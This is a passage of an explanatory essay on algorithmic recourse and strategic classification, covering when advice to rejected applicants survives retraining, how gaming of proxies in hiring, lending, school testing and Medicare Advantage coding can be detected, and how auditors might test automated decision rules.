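Those other models had learned only from people who had not yet received advice. In practice, an institution will eventually retrain its rule on data that include people who followed the advice.

In König and colleagues' Covid example, half of the hospital's visitors are vaccinated. The first rule admits everyone without symptoms, so both older methods advise the people it turns away to suppress their symptoms. If they all take cough drops, they all get in, although about 95 percent of them are infected. The hospital then refits its rule on equal numbers of original visitors and people who followed the advice. The new rule turns away everyone who is unvaccinated, with or without symptoms. Only about 13 percent of the people who followed the advice still get in, because they were already vaccinated.

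In 2025, König and colleagues, now a largely different team, worked out when advice survives retraining. They call advice valid if the refitted rule still accepts every record that the old rule accepted, however many people have followed the advice. They prove that advice is valid if, among people with the same new record, knowing who followed the advice would not help to predict the outcome. Without hidden shared causes, there are only two ways for this to fail:

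- The advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome.
- The advice, or the rejection that led to it, depends on an effect of the outcome.

The commit generator is a case of the first kind. Suppose the job now requires only average skill, so the hiring firm accepts applicants whose training and GitHub activity add up to at least 0. An applicant with −1 of each uses the generator to add 2 units of activity, which gives a record of −1 for training and 1 for activity. Originally, half of the people with that record had the required skill, which was just enough for acceptance. This applicant's chance of having the skill is still 8 percent. Once such applicants enter the data, fewer than half of the people with that record have the skill, and the refitted rule rejects everyone who has the record.

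The 2025 paper applies the same equations to psychiatric patients who want to spend a day outside the hospital. The staff predict each patient's risk of self-harm from a long-term risk score and a quick mood test. If patients learn to give better answers on the test, the staff will come to rely on the long-term score, and patients with a bad long-term score will have to stay inside however they answer.

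### When advice to get a degree fails

The second kind of failure is more surprising because it can affect people who have followed good advice. König and colleagues show this with their invented example, in which a degree raises the chance of being qualified from 45 to 55 percent.

In this example, qualification also depends on autonomy, or how well applicants work on their own, which the firm can't record. Autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and other applicants if it is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but other applicants are active only if they are qualified. The firm accepts anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified, so it rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

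All the rejected applicants have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all got a degree, only those above 0.45 would become qualified, which is 18 percent of them (0.10/0.55). All of them would also become active on GitHub, so their records would look the same as those of the original graduates, of whom 55 percent are qualified.

Suppose that the firm refits its rule on 1,000 people, of whom 200 followed the advice:

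| People with a degree and GitHub activity | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Original graduates | 400 | 220 |
| People who followed the advice | 200 | 36 |
| Total | 600 | 256 |

Only 43 percent of the people with both features are now qualified, so the refitted rule rejects all of them. The paper's appendix gives 48 percent, which leads to the same decision. The rule also rejects the 400 original graduates, who never received advice. By the same calculation, the rule would start to reject them once about 7 percent of the people in the data had followed the advice.

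This result qualifies the 2022 paper's claim that any accurate rule will reflect real improvement. The proof of that claim assumes that people change a cause regardless of their GitHub activity. But the firm advises only people it has rejected, and it rejected them partly because they had no GitHub activity. Getting the degree then hides what their lack of activity had indicated about their autonomy.

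The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended the degree, because an 18 percent chance is far below any sensible target. The subgroup version does not use GitHub activity, so it would have estimated the chance at 55 percent. It would have recommended the degree if the target was 50 percent, so setting a demanding target gives some protection.

The 2025 paper also proves that advice to change only causes remains valid in two cases. In the first, the unrecorded influences are new each time, like the weather and the choice of test questions in the psychiatric example. In the second, people's new records are as informative about the unrecorded influences as their old ones were. The hiring model is an example of the second case because training raises GitHub activity by the same amount for everyone, which leaves the gap between the two features unchanged.

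In real cases, some of the unrecorded factors behind a person's result may change between attempts while others stay the same. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam, goes to the lecturer's office hours and then retakes it. Such changes are a problem for the individual version of the method, which assumes that these factors, the person's noise terms, stay the same.

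### The admissions test

König and colleagues simulated how much damage retraining does in five artificial settings and one based on real student records. For the student setting, they fitted linear causal equations to the records and predicted whether a student's first-year college grades would be above the median. They retrained the model on data in which one third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice.

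In the admissions setting, retraining lowered the acceptance rate by about 80 percentage points for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but made no difference for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. In the artificial settings, the rate fell by 1 to 98 points under the older methods and again did not fall under improvement-focused advice.

The researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so the older methods were bound to recommend changing effects. The admissions equations also meet the second condition, so the proof already guaranteed that the improvement-focused advice would stay valid. The test therefore shows how badly the older advice can fail when gaming is easy, but not how often this happens to real applicants.

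Advice can also stop working without any retraining if places are limited. Suppose a firm interviews the best 20 of 100 applicants and tells 10 of the others how to match the score of the person in twentieth place. If they all succeed, 30 people will compete for 20 interviews. Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, train a program to give advice that allows for such changes in the applicant pool. In their simulations, its advice balanced being feasible with staying valid better than existing methods did, but they have not tested it on real applicants.

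### Improvement can make decisions less accurate

A lender's decisions can become less accurate even if its advice really makes borrowers more reliable. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that this happens if the lender starts with the most accurate rule and its advice takes people only as far as the threshold.

If the rule rejects a borrower who has a 10 percent chance of repaying, the chance of a mistake is 10 percent. If the borrower follows the advice and becomes as reliable as other people at the threshold, who have a 50 percent chance of repaying, the rule accepts them and the chance of a mistake rises to 50 percent. If the borrower games the rule instead, it accepts someone who still has a 10 percent chance of repaying, so the chance of a mistake is 90 percent.

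Fokkema and colleagues calculate how the error rate changes when everyone the rule rejects follows the advice, in a population where half of the people have a good outcome. It rises from a little over 10 percent to 31 percent if their outcomes improve, and to 50 percent if they don't. The researchers conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliable enough for wide use.

But the error rate is a narrow measure of whether advice does good. In the same example, the share of people with a good outcome, such as being able to repay a loan, rises from 50 to 69 percent. The share of the population who get a loan and then default also rises, from 6 to 31 percent, because the old rule rejected most of the people who now default. Whether the advice does more good than harm depends on how bad a default is for the lender and the borrower.

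Errors increase because the advice takes people only as far as the threshold. If it had to give everyone a 95 percent chance of repaying, the lender would be wrong about only 5 percent of the people who followed it, compared with about 12 percent when the lender rejected them. Fokkema and colleagues note that some methods already take people past the threshold to give them more realistic records. But these methods don't check the probability of a good outcome, so they avoid extra errors only by luck.

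A lender can also raise its threshold in advance to allow for the advice, as the hiring firm did for the commit generator. If the advice doesn't improve anyone's ability to repay, this again only restores the original decisions. If the advice does help, the error rate can fall below its original level, because some borrowers who would have got a loan anyway now have to become more reliable to get one.

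Fokkema and colleagues also tested ten models on three public datasets about income and credit, simulating outcomes as if everyone who followed the advice improved. Errors increased in most cases. On the income data, advice to move to the nearest accepted record raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21 to 30 percent but lowered that of boosted trees from 15 to 5 percent. The proof requires a model that is fairly accurate about the people it rejects, and some of the exceptions may have occurred because the model was not. On one of the credit datasets, only 7 percent of people had a bad outcome, and the results were too noisy to show whether errors rose or fell.

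### What nobody has tested on real applicants

How well improvement-focused advice works depends on the accuracy of its causal model. In the hiring example, the subgroup version recommended 2.64 units of training for a 95 percent chance of reaching the required skill. Suppose that determined people train more and teach themselves more, and that a unit of training actually adds only 0.6 units of skill. The causal graph leaves out determination, so the firm gives the same advice, but only about 71 percent of the people who follow it reach the required skill.

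König and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that causal graphs and full causal models are rarely available, and that hidden shared causes are hard to test for. Later work has not removed this limitation. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, which designs the rule and the advice together, also assumes that the institution knows the causal structure.

The outcomes in all these tests are simulated, partly because there are few real ones to study. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports that its authors knew of no public dataset about real recourse. The best-known studies use old records of incomes, loans and criminal defendants, or artificial data. The closest real example it gives is the list of standard reasons that American lenders give to people they reject. Reason 24, for instance, is that the applicant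 has too many bank cards with balances that are high compared with their credit limits. It doesn't specify how many cards are too many or how far to reduce the balances.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave advice to a random selection of rejected people and then measured the outcome the rule was meant to predict. The closest is an experiment by Homonoff and colleagues, in which messages about credit scores led student-loan borrowers to make fewer late payments. Borrowers who logged in saw their score and two of the main reasons for it, such as a short credit history. In a survey, borrowers who had received the messages were less likely to overestimate their scores. They may therefore have paid on time because they learned that their credit was worse than they had thought, and not because they learned from the listed reasons what to change.

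## How can anyone tell a real improvement from a changed proxy?

Suppose three applicants now have the same record at the hiring firm, with training and GitHub activity both 1 unit above average, but they reached it in different ways. The skill figures in the table are averages for people who start with each old record.

| What the applicant did | Old record (training, activity) | New record | Skill before | Skill after |
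|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added 1 unit of training | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generated 2 units of activity | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taught themselves to program better | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

The firm predicts a skill of 1 for all three applicants. If it kept the old records, it could see that the first applicant had trained. But it would still need information from outside the records to tell the applicant with the generator from the self-taught one, because the same numbers changed by the same amounts for both.

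### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct way to tell is to measure the outcome after people have changed their features. Suppose the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 1 and tests their skill. Applicants who used a generator to reach the threshold have an average skill of 0.47, while those who trained to reach it average 1. If everyone at the threshold had used a generator, testing about 17 of them would usually be enough to show that their average was below 1.

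The same test is much less informative about any one applicant. About a quarter of the generator users have a skill above 1, compared with half of those who trained. If the two groups are equally large, an applicant with a skill above 1 still has about a one in three chance of having used the generator.

To tell whether applicants improved, the firm also needs to know how skilled they were before, but it rejected them the first time and never tested them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a rule learns from. An institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, but the people it rejects have the most reason to change their features. Someone who improves but stays below the threshold has no recorded outcome from before or after the improvement.

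The firm could estimate the missing values from old records. Its rule predicts an average skill of 0.47 for people who start in the band just below the threshold, so a measured average of 0.47 afterwards suggests nobody improved. This works only if the rule accurately predicts the skill of rejected applicants. Suppose past interviewers had also relied on personal recommendations, which the firm didn't record. Rejected applicants would then be less skilled than their records suggest. If their average was 0.17, the firm would mistake an improvement of 0.3 for no change.

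An institution can learn how the people it normally rejects would have done by accepting or testing a random sample of them. The hiring firm can test each applicant in an afternoon. This is more expensive for a lender. If 40 percent of the borrowers just below its threshold would default, lending to 100 of them produces about 40 defaults. A parole board can hardly release prisoners at random. Credit bureaus may record whether rejected borrowers repay loans they get elsewhere, but another lender approved these borrowers, so they may be better risks than the rest.

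Outcomes also take time to observe. A lender that waits three years to see who repays a loan learns about changes people made under a rule it may have since replaced.

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the recorded outcome is itself a proxy, as rearrest is for a parole board that cares about violence. Suppose the hiring firm has no skill test and uses managers' ratings as its outcome, and that managers are impressed by busy GitHub profiles:

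rating = 0.75 × skill + 0.25 × GitHub activity

An applicant who generates 2 units of GitHub activity gets a rating half a point higher, so the firm's data show an improvement although nobody has learned anything. A rule fitted to these ratings would give GitHub activity a weight of 0.625 and training 0.375, instead of weighting them equally. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, because GitHub activity affects both the score and the rating used to check it.

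### Using a measure that nobody was rewarded for

One way to tell is to measure the outcome a second time, with something that nobody had a reason to game. American schools provide a lot of evidence on how this works. States reward and punish schools based on state test results, while the federal government gives samples of students a separate exam, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which doesn't affect any student's graduation or any teacher's pay. A school can raise its state test results by teaching children to read better or by drilling them on the kinds of questions the test contains. If students read better, their NAEP results should rise too.

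In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the test to finish high school, and the state judged teachers and principals partly by the results. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the country as a whole.

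The results in mathematics were more mixed. Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over four years, clearly more than the national average, so much of that improvement was probably real. Their gains on the state test were even larger. Texas eighth graders did only slightly better than the nation on NAEP, while their state test scores rose sharply.

The gap between Black and white students in Texas grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, until it was about half as large as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues point out that some students were getting nearly everything right on the state test, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. But this can't explain the large overall gains, since students already at the top of the scale can't show further progress.

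The state published its questions after each test and used very similar ones the next year, so schools could tailor their preparation closely to the test. Klein and colleagues consider such preparation a plausible explanation, though they did not measure how much of the gain it produced. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky teachers credited early gains on their own state's test much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Education Week (2008), which quotes Koretz calling the Kentucky gains "bogus", reports that fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

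Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, two in science and one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. Students who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But schools' average scores on the state test had correlations of only −0.07 to 0.21 with their averages on the other tests. School averages on the other tests were closely correlated with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88. In these schools, the state test was therefore of some use for comparing students but almost useless for comparing schools, which was one of Texas's uses for it. The researchers warn that 20 schools from one part of the state may not be typical.

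### When two measures disagree

Larger gains on one test than on another don't prove that the extra gains are false. The tests may cover different material, and a state may have good reasons to teach what its own test covers. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined the individual questions on both tests to see whether such differences explained the Texas results. Differences in the skills tested and the question format accounted for fourth graders' extra gains on the state test, but not for eighth graders'. Fourth graders may therefore have really improved at what the state tested. Whether that counts as improvement depends on whether the outcome of interest is those skills or reading and mathematics in general.

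Students may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. This lowers their scores, but it shouldn't affect the *gains* as long as their effort stays about the same from year to year.

States can also change what counts as a pass. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* describes how Oklahoma reported better results in 2024 after lowering its standard for proficiency. Under the old standard, the results would have been the same as the year before or slightly worse. This is one reason Klein and colleagues compared average scores instead of pass rates. Pass rates also miss any change among students far above or below the threshold.

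Students can make real gains even when their scores are inflated. A study of 23 states between 2005 and 2009, reported by Education Week (2010), found that results usually rose on both the state tests and NAEP, but faster on the state tests. In eighth-grade reading, 20 of the 21 states with enough data had more students reaching the proficient level on the state test, and 17 had more students reaching the basic level on NAEP. More recently, the two kinds of test have also shown different losses. *A Tale of Two Tests* (Vahle and Hitt, 2025) reports that Missouri's NAEP scores have fallen sharply since the pandemic, while scores on its own test have fallen slightly or not at all.

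The hiring firm could use the same method by giving a random sample of applicants a supervised programming test that doesn't affect their chances. If scores under the firm's rule rise by half a point from one year to the next but test results don't change, applicants have probably been gaming the rule. The results would describe applicants as a group, just as NAEP gives results for states but not for individual students or schools. If the firm then began using the test in hiring, applicants would have a reason to prepare for it too. That might do little harm if the test is hard to fake, but the firm would need another independent measure to find out.

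### Checking what people report

An institution can also check records directly, which works for individuals as well as groups. Checking everyone is expensive, so institutions usually check some people at random and punish those who lied. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) work out when this makes honesty the best response. Their examples include agencies that use both government records and what people say about themselves to decide who gets housing for the homeless.

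Suppose help is worth 1 to an applicant who doesn't qualify but could get it by lying. The agency checks the report with probability φ. If it does, the applicant loses the help and pays a fine c. The expected gain from lying is

(1 − φ) × 1 − φ × c = 1 − (1 + c)φ

Honesty is therefore the best response if φ is at least 1/(1 + c). With a fine four times as large as the value of the help, checking one report in five is enough. With no fine, the agency would have to check every report, since a liar who gets caught is no worse off than an honest applicant.

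When everyone above a threshold gets help, the best policy is to check all suspicious reports with the same probability. A report is suspicious if it leads to acceptance but the truth might have led to rejection. The agency doesn't need to check applicants whose government records alone show that they qualify. The probability should be equal because people would otherwise choose the lies that are checked less often. For example, if the agency checked claims about drug use more often than claims about income, people would lie about income. Suppose 300 reports are suspicious and the agency can check 60. Each report then has a 20 percent chance of being checked, so the fine must be at least four times the value of the help to deter lying.

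In this model, people can only tell the truth or lie. In 2023, a partly different team, Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, added the option of really changing a feature. Let u be the value of acceptance, C the fine, α the chance of a check and k the effort of the real change. Lying is worth u − α(u + C) on average, and the real change is worth u − k. Someone for whom acceptance is worth the effort will prefer the real change if

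k ≤ α(u + C)

Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to a borrower, the fine for lying is also $1,000, and the lender checks 30 percent of the applications it would accept. A borrower caught lying loses the loan and pays the fine, so a lie costs $600 on average. Borrowers who can meet the requirements with less than $600 worth of effort will do so. The others will lie, since that leaves them $400 better off on average than getting no loan. If the lender checks half of the applications, nobody gains by lying.

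Checking all accepted applicants with equal probability is again the best policy, both for an institution that cares only about its own returns and for one that wants as many people as possible to make real changes. An institution can also benefit from spending part of its budget on making real change easier. In one of the paper's examples, even a self-interested institution should spend nearly half of its budget this way. But people can use advice on what to change to work out what to lie about. Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) show that self-interested institutions will often withhold advice for this reason, and that subsidies for real change make them more willing to give it.

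### True records of changes that don't help

These checks compare the features people report with the features they have, so they do not show whether changing a feature affected the outcome. The 2023 paper assumes that people who really change their features become better qualified, which is true of someone who pays off a debt but not of someone who installs a commit generator. An applicant who reports generated commits would pass the checks, because the commits really are on GitHub. Someone who paid to be added to a stranger's credit card would also pass, because the account really is on their credit record.

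Checks can lead people to switch from lying to another kind of gaming. Suppose some applicants claim to have more GitHub activity than they do, and the firm starts comparing their claims with the website. Using a program to generate activity is much quicker than training, so the applicants who used to lie will do that instead. The firm will have more accurate records without having more skilled applicants.

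To catch applicants who use a generator to add commits, the firm would have to check how the feature changed, for instance by asking applicants to explain their published code. Someone who wrote the code can usually do this, unlike someone who installed a generator. But to design such a check, the firm has to know that writing code builds skill and generating commits doesn't. Similarly, a university can confirm that an applicant has a degree but not how much they learned.

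*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution that can check each feature at a different rate. In the main example, a lender uses three features. A credential can only be earned, income can be raised or faked, and a statement of assets can only be faked. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant, and anyone caught faking loses it and incurs a penalty of 1. The table shows the applicant's cost for each way of getting accepted, including the risk of getting caught.

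| Way of getting accepted | No checks | 5% chance of getting caught | 40% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake a higher income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant overstates their assets if the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, but earns the credential if it is 40 percent. Two lenders with the same rule and the same applicants could therefore see different responses, gaming at one and real effort at the other, just because one checks more. A lender also may not have to drop an informative feature just because it is easy to fake.

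A 40 percent chance of getting caught is more than the lender needs, since 15 percent is enough to stop people from faking income and 20 percent is enough to stop them from faking assets. Checking more than that does harm if checks sometimes flag honest people by mistake. Suppose checking often enough to catch 20 percent of fakes also flags 2 percent of honest applicants. Doubling the number of checks would flag 4 percent of honest applicants without deterring anyone else from faking. In the simplest version of the model, once checks are frequent enough to stop all gaming, everyone they flag is honest.

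People tempted to cheat respond only to the chance of getting caught multiplied by what they would lose, so rare checks with harsh penalties can deter them as well as frequent checks with mild ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm will prefer the rare checks and harsh penalties, because checks cost it money and it doesn't bear the harm to people it wrongly accuses. Someone who also counted that harm would choose more checks and milder penalties.

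### Comparing insurers with similar patients

An institution that deals with a few large organisations instead of many individuals can compare how they treat similar cases. Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, pays private insurers to cover many of its members through Medicare Advantage. An insurer gets more money for members with more recorded diagnoses, because sick people usually need more care. Adding a diagnosis to someone's record raises the payment without making that person any sicker. Reporting diagnoses that patients don't have, known as upcoding, is illegal.

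Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, ask how the government could find the insurers that do this most. In their model, each insurer chooses the share of members, d, for whom it reports a certain diagnosis. If the true share is d\*, the insurer maximises

R(d) − λ × c(d − d\*)

R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating, including the risk of a penalty. The number λ measures how reluctant an insurer is to game the system, so the insurers that game it most have the lowest λ.

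The government sees d but not d\*, and this makes it impossible to work out λ. Let R(d) = d and c(x) = x². The insurer's best choice is then

d = d\* + 1/(2λ)

Suppose an insurer reports the diagnosis for 10 percent of its members. If the true share is 5 percent, λ is 10. If it is 9 percent, λ is 50, and if it is 10 percent, the insurer isn't exaggerating and λ is infinite. The government can be sure only that λ is at least 5, its value if every reported diagnosis were false.

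One might rank insurers by this lower bound and investigate those with the lowest. Chang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two insurers:

| | True share | λ | Reported share | Lower bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 5% | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| Insurer 2 | 12% | 30 | about 14% | 3.66 |

Insurer 1 doubles its true figure, while Insurer 2 exaggerates by less than two percentage points. But Insurer 2 has the lower bound, so the government would investigate the wrong insurer. In this example the bound is 1/(2d), so ranking insurers by it is the same as ranking them by how many diagnoses they report, which makes insurers with sicker members look worse.

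It would help to know what both insurers would report for the same members. With Insurer 2's members, Insurer 1 would report 17 percent instead of 14. With Insurer 1's members, Insurer 2 would report about 7 percent instead of 10. Insurer 1 reports more in both cases. Chang and colleagues prove that if two insurers face the same payments and the same basic costs of exaggerating, the one that would report more for a given population has the lower λ. The government can therefore rank insurers without knowing how many of their members are really ill.

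Nobody can observe what one insurer would have reported for another's members, so it has to be estimated. Chang and colleagues treat the choice of insurer like a medical treatment and estimate its effect on the chance of a diagnosis, by comparing members with similar characteristics. This requires several assumptions:

- The recorded characteristics include everything that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their chance of having the illness.
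- Those characteristics are themselves true. This is doubtful if they include earlier diagnoses from the same insurer.
- Every insurer has some members of each kind.
- Any difference that remains between insurers is due to gaming, and not, for example, to better doctors who find more illness.

A ranking also doesn't show how much any insurer exaggerates. Chance differences would put one insurer at the top even if all of them were honest, and the one at the bottom would look honest even if they all exaggerated heavily.

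### How well does the ranking work?

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 20 insurers and 500 members each. When the insurers' members differed a lot, the best version of the method found 86 percent of the five worst offenders within seven investigations, while a standard method that looks for unusual records found 52 percent. Unusual records are a poor guide because gaming can be common and a false diagnosis can look ordinary. Ranking insurers by the share of members with the diagnosis did worse than picking insurers at random when the differences between their members were greatest.

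The advantage depended on those differences. When all insurers had similar members, the version that had done best did no better than the method that looks for unusual records. The simulated data also satisfied all the assumptions, so this test shows that the method can work under those conditions but doesn't establish whether it works on real insurers.

The researchers could not easily get private insurers' records, so they tested on claims for 37,893 people covered directly by Medicare. Doctors and hospitals may also have reasons to record extra diagnoses under this coverage. The researchers treated each state as one insurer, ranked the states by how often similar people got a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes, and compared this ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care.

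States that ranked higher for suspected gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, which fits a common suspicion that these providers upcode the most. But the correlations were weak. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the for-profit share of outpatient physical therapy and speech clinics. It was the only one of the top five that was significant at the 5 percent level, and with 104 comparisons, about five would reach that level by chance. The correlation with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals was 0.27. Chang and colleagues call this result exploratory and acknowledge that differences in the quality of care could explain it.

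### More diagnoses or more illness?

Official estimates of the problem in Medicare Advantage also compare similar people. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that in 2024 members of private plans had risk scores about 14 percent higher than similar people in traditional Medicare because the plans recorded more diagnoses. Medicare uses these scores to set its payments to the plans. MedPAC projects a difference of about 10 percent for 2026. By law, the government cuts the plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent to offset the extra diagnoses, but this still leaves the scores about 4 percent too high and results in $22 billion of extra payments.

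The gap has shrunk mainly because Medicare changed the rule. Between 2024 and 2026, it phased in a new formula designed to reduce the effect of differences in how diagnoses are recorded. According to MedPAC, the phase-in lowered the gap by 2.9 percentage points a year.

The size of the gap is disputed. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which puts the difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The group has an obvious interest in a low figure, but insurers aren't the only ones who dispute MedPAC's estimates. Becker's, in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, also reports that the agency's leaders published conflicting ones.

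A large gap would not show how much upcoding contributes to it. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every condition, so some of the extra diagnoses in private plans are probably real conditions that traditional Medicare would have missed. Others are fraudulent. MedPAC says that the available data often make it impossible to separate these causes. This may not matter much for setting payments, since the formula overpays in both cases. However, a flat cut treats careful and dishonest insurers alike. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose scores were inflated by less than the legal cut, while eight organisations had scores more than 20 percent above those in traditional Medicare.

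The distinction matters much more when someone wants to accuse a particular insurer. An insurer that sends nurses to look for untreated diabetes could rank as high as one that invents diagnoses, and investigators could tell them apart only by reviewing patients' medical records or examining the patients again. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use a ranking like theirs to attack others, and that not everyone is equally able to defend themselves. A large insurer can hire lawyers and auditors to answer an accusation, but a job applicant or borrower may never learn of one. The researchers recommend first running the method alongside existing investigations, without acting on its results.

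## What can an audit of an automated decision system establish?

An auditor of a hiring or lending rule usually has only a file of past decisions and a way to run the rule on new records, whereas a medical investigator may be able to have patients examined again. Auditors mostly measure how well the rule predicted past outcomes, compare acceptance rates between groups, test whether changing a single input changes the score, and review the explanations that rejected people receive.

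The hiring firm's rule can pass all four tests while applicants use commit generators to get interviews. As before, the rule weights training and GitHub activity equally, and the threshold is 1. The generator is worth using for anyone who starts less than one point below the threshold.

### Four tests of the hiring rule

An accuracy test compares the rule's predictions with outcomes the firm has already recorded. On data from before anyone adapted, the rule explains 75 percent of the variation in skill, the most any rule using these two features can explain. A rule that scored training alone would explain only 50 percent, so an auditor who ranked the two rules by accuracy would prefer the one that rewards use of the generator. The same test on adapted applicants would give a different result, because those who now pass have an average score of 1.29 but an average skill of 0.98. However, an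 auditor working in the first year may have only the old outcomes.

To test for disparities, the auditor divides a group's acceptance rate by the highest rate of any group. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose applicants in group B have on average 0.25 units less training than those in group A but are otherwise alike.

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio |
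|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adapts | 21% | 15% | 0.74 |
| After everyone in reach uses the generator | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| After everyone in reach trains instead | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |

The rule fails this test at first but passes once people start gaming it, even though nobody has learned anything. The ratio would have risen by the same amount if they had all trained instead.

In the third test, the auditor changes one entry in a record and runs the rule again. If changing an applicant's recorded sex doesn't affect the score, the rule doesn't use sex directly. The test measures a feature's effect on the score Ŷ, not on the outcome Y. One more unit of recorded training and one more unit of GitHub activity each add half a point, so the two look equally important, although only training adds skill. The test also understates how much real training raises the score, because it leaves out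 the extra GitHub activity that real training brings.

Finally, an auditor can check whether the firm's explanations match its rule. Suppose an applicant with a training of 1 and an activity of −1 scores 0. The firm tells them that their low GitHub activity lowered their score by half a point, and that 2 more units of activity would get them an interview. Both statements are correct under the rule. But the applicant can act on them by installing a program that generates GitHub activity, which doesn't improve the outcome the rule predicts.

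When applied to data from before anyone adapted, all four tests use only the old records and the rule, so even more careful versions could not distinguish the original hiring model from the reversed one. The reversed model produces the same records, but in it adding commits is a real improvement.

Miller and colleagues suggest thinking of exposure to a rule as a treatment, in the medical sense, and of improvement as its effect on the outcome. To measure improvement, an auditor has to estimate how the people who faced the rule would have turned out without it. In the paper's model everyone faces the rule, so there is no untreated group to compare them with.

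### Records that would close the gap

Outcomes from after the rule came into use can show that its scores predict less accurately than they did, but the decline may have a cause other than gaming. If borrowers default more often than their scores predict, they may have gamed the rule, or a recession may have raised the default rate.

Knowing when people's features changed helps separate these explanations. Suppose the firm publishes its rule in March, and in April applicants' GitHub activity jumps while their training stays the same. A recession wouldn't cause that pattern. Some of these applicants may have taught themselves to program, as we saw with the three identical records, but it's unlikely that thousands did so in a month.

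With dated records, an auditor can also run a much smaller experiment by testing only applicants who started in the band just below the threshold. Detecting the effect of training across all applicants took about 2,800 skill tests, mostly of people who never respond to the rule. The average skill in the band is 0.47 beforehand and 1 after everyone in it has trained, and about 30 people in each group are enough to detect that difference. If half of the band uses the generator instead, the difference halves and the auditor needs about 135 people in each group.

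The auditor still needs a comparison group that had no reason to adapt. Earlier versions of the rule can supply one if the firm kept them and recorded when each was in use. Applicants who faced a version that ignored GitHub activity had no reason to fake it. But they applied in a different year, when the firm may have been attracting different people. To avoid this problem, the firm could introduce a new rule in half of its offices, chosen by lottery, and test applicants' skill in all of them. The data also lack outcomes for people the rule rejects, and the firm could collect some by accepting a few people at random from below the threshold.

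Institutions have reasons to refuse some of these requests. Dated histories reveal more about people than a single record does, and old versions of a rule may be trade secrets. Random approvals cost a lender money. An auditor who gets only part of the data can still learn something, as long as they report which comparison is missing.

### A possible audit sequence

The sequence below combines methods from research on gaming, recourse and causal inference. No regulator prescribes it, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

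1. Write down the outcome that the rule should predict, and choose a measure of it that affects nobody's acceptance or pay. For the hiring firm, this could be a supervised programming test.
2. Collect every version of the rule and the dates when it was in use. Run each version on a random sample of real records from that period, and check that the results match the decisions people received.
3. For each feature, ask applicants and people who know the field how someone could change it, how long that would take and whether it would affect the outcome. Include the quick and dishonest ways.
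4. Compare people's features before and after each version took effect. Look for scores that pile up at the threshold, and for features that rise without the others that normally rise with them.
5. Measure the outcome for people who moved up to a given score, and compare it with the outcome for people who already had that score.
6. Estimate how the people who moved would have done otherwise, from their earlier records or, better, from a randomised change in the rule.
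7. Collect the reasons that the institution gave to rejected people. Randomly vary which of several true reasons people receive, and find out whether those who act on each reason have better outcomes.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 after the institution retrains the rule.

At the hiring firm, the auditor would probably learn about the generator within a day in step 3, because any programmer could describe it. Steps 4 and 5 would show whether enough applicants were using it to matter. If applicants who moved up to a score of 1 have an average skill of 0.74, that looks bad in step 5, because people who already had that score average 1. But step 6 shows that they would have averaged 0.47 without the rule, so about half of the apparent improvement is real.

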